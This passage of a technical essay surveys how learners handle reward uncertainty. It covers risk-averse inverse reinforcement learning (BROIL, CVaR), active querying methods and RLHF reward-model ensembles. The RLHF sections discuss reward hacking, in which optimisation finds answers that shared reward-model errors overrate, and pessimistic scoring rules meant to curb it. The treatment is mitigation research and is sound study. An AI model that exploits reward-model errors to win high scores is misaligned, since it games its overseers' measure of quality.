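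In a second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid to an exit and kept to white cells. This was evidence that red cells were worse, but not of how much worse. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior with $\beta=10$ and measured CVaR over the worst 5%. The mean-optimal policy took a shortcut through the red cells. The policy with $\lambda=0$ still crossed one red cell, because some of the sampled rewards penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, which made a long detour risky too.

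They also tried defining $\psi$ as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. With $\lambda=0$, the policy then avoided red cells completely. This definition also helps a cautious planner because adding a constant to one candidate reward, or applying potential shaping to it, changes both returns equally if the starting states are the same, which leaves the difference unchanged.

BROIL's policies had a higher expected return and CVaR than those from maximum entropy IRL and from a method that plans for the worst possible reward. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the result doesn't show how safe they would be under the true reward. In the 2026 gridworld tests described earlier, maximising CVaR made almost no difference to the return under the true reward.

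BROIL's experiments with demonstrations also give every reward a weight vector of length 1. This assumes equal stakes under every reward, which can understate how bad a rare disaster would be. If the delivery robot rescaled its two rewards, (10, 6) and (−100, 6), to length 1, it would take the shortcut whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.41 instead of 0.957.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can also use the posterior to check a policy from a point estimate. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) presents a method that calculates the policy's loss under each sampled reward and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. With 2,000 samples, the 1,900th loss estimates the level that the true loss stays below with 95% probability. To allow for sampling error, the method reports the 1,916th instead. Another way to bound the loss is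 to assume the worst possible reward, which puts all its weight on the feature where the policy differs most from the expert. Such a reward may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations, so the bound is often too pessimistic to be useful.

If the possible loss is too high, the learner can ask for more information. Suppose the delivery robot can ask a person whether the surface is safe, which reduces its reward by 1. It can then take the shortcut if the surface is safe and the road if it isn't, for an expected value of $0.98\times10+0.02\times6-1=8.92$, compared with 7.8 for taking the shortcut without asking. But a robot that plans with a point estimate, whether the posterior mean or the MAP reward, treats the reward as known, so it subtracts 1 for asking and assigns no value to the answer.

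*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines a point estimate with the full posterior. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for the MAP reward.
2. For each state, calculate that policy's loss under every sampled reward, and take the 95% quantile.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest quantile, and update the posterior.
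4. Repeat until the highest quantile falls below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the best possible return.

In one set of grids, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. Brown, Cui and Niekum also tested a version in which the robot shows a path and the expert marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method, which looks for the path that would reveal most about the reward, learned more from each query but took 866 seconds per query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

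Bajgar and colleagues (2025) point out that a high loss from a state may be due to a later decision. In their example, one action in the first state earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible loss is $4+0.9\times20=22$ from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If both starting states are equally likely and the expert answers reliably, asking about the first state lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second would lower it to 1.

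Their own method, PAC-EIG, is designed to find a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its loss is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It compares the policy's action in every state with each alternative and classifies that action as correct, nearly correct or wrong. It then requests the demonstration expected to reduce uncertainty about these classifications the most. A second method, Reward-EIG, reduces uncertainty about the reward itself. It may request demonstrations to determine exactly how bad a state is even when it is already clear that the policy should avoid that state, which is useful for understanding an animal's motives but not for choosing a policy.

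Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its goal after a finite expected number of queries, even with a noisy Boltzmann expert. Their upper bound is very loose, at about 1.5 trillion queries for 100 states, four actions, $\beta=4$, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$. On a 10 by 10 grid with two starting states, 50 queries were enough for a version that gives more weight to the states the policy visits often. This version did much better than ActiveVaR, but on an 8 by 8 grid where every starting state was equally likely, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new methods.

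Another approach, Thompson sampling, draws one candidate at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for it, updates the posterior and draws again. Each decision uses a single candidate, but over many rounds the draws reflect the whole posterior. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply it to learning from comparisons between pairs of attempts. They prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method explores but isn't cautious. The delivery robot would have a 98% chance of taking the shortcut on its first trip.

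### Reward models for language models

A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A second stage trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

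A single reward model resembles a MAP estimate. Training adjusts its parameters to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible, and a penalty on large parameters acts as a Gaussian prior. An ensemble consists of separately trained reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and the average of their scores resembles a posterior mean. The case for using the mean reward also applies to RLHF. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective doesn't depend on the reward, so for any fixed policy, the expected objective under the posterior equals the objective under the mean reward.

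The analogy is loose in several ways. Training may stop before it reaches a peak, or reach one that isn't the highest. The ensemble's members are then approximate peaks, which may not occur in proportion to their posterior probability. Their scores can also have different scales and offsets, so averaging them may give some members more influence than others.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ models whose errors have variance $s^2$ and average correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

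$$s^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share. With five models and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average error is still $0.92s^2$, but the average variance of the scores around their mean is only $0.08s^2$. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't identify errors that all the models share.

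Such errors matter more when a program searches for high scores, because it tends to find answers that the models overrate. For errors with roughly Gaussian tails, Afrin and Shihab show that the best-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard deviations of the average error, apart from any constant offset. That is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 answers and 3.3 for 256. If the model and prior were right, an exact posterior mean wouldn't have this problem, because the expected true reward of whichever answer the program picked would equal that answer's score. Systematic overrating is therefore a sign that the ensemble's average isn't a true posterior mean.

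### Averages and pessimistic scores

Many researchers lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this rule prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. The rule therefore fails when every member overrates it.

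Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big],$$

where $\kappa$ controls the amount of caution. A very large $\kappa$ gives the mean, and a $\kappa$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\kappa$. Suppose eight models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, for a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64:

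| κ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score well below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\kappa$ to the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, though they acknowledge that the two can differ. They also cite earlier experiments in which pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward models, though taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

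BayesianPRM, introduced by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026), averages several reward estimates but favors the lower ones. It applies to models that estimate, after each step of a solution, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Twenty small networks, or "heads", make separate estimates from the same underlying language model. Another network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the heads that are likely to be reliable for a given partial solution. The program then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is its estimate, and averages the estimates with the new weights. If two heads start with equal weights and estimate 0.9 and 0.7, the result is 0.704 instead of 0.8.

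Qiao and colleagues used each method to pick the best of 16 solutions to image-based reasoning problems. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 54.96% |
| Equal average of the heads | 55.35% |
| Average weighted by reliability | 55.74% |
| Average weighted towards low estimates | 55.87% |
| BayesianPRM (both adjustments) | 56.50% |

The equal average beat the single model by only 0.39 points and did worse on two of the four benchmarks. Results on a single benchmark typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points between training runs, so this gain could be due to chance. BayesianPRM beat the equal average by about three times as much. BayesianPRM also reduced the mean squared error of the estimates to 0.173, from 0.209 for the single model.

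The cautious step improved average accuracy, which it shouldn't do if the original weights were a correct posterior. Qiao and colleagues explain that the training data often come from a stronger model than the one that later solves the problems, so the estimates are too high. The step therefore corrects a bias and isn't a form of risk aversion. They found that both too much and too little caution lowered accuracy, and that the best amount varied between benchmarks.

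### What caution and computation cost

A defender of the mean reward can reply that expected value already accounts for disasters. The delivery robot gives up 1.8 per trip on average by taking the road. If −100 understates the damage, the designer should change that number. At −1,000, for example, the shortcut's expected value is −10.2, and the mean-optimal policy takes the road.

This reply depends on the small probabilities being accurate. If the chance of disaster were 4% instead of 2%, the shortcut would be worth 5.6 on average, less than the road. A sampler can easily misestimate such a small probability, and the model may leave out the possibility altogether. The risk also doesn't average out over many trips, as bad luck tends to, because if the robot is wrong about the reward, it is wrong on every trip until it finds out.

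A point estimate is easier to justify when computation is limited, because a gradient search for the MAP reward avoids the computation that sampling requires. A learner that estimates the mean by sampling has already done most of that computation. If it keeps the samples, it can also use them to calculate CVaR or choose queries, although BROIL's linear program grows with the number of samples.

For language models, five separate reward models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. BayesianPRM avoids most of this extra compute because its heads share a language model with 8 billion parameters and add only about 18 million trained parameters. But a flaw in the shared model can affect all twenty estimates, so the heads may agree on a wrong answer.
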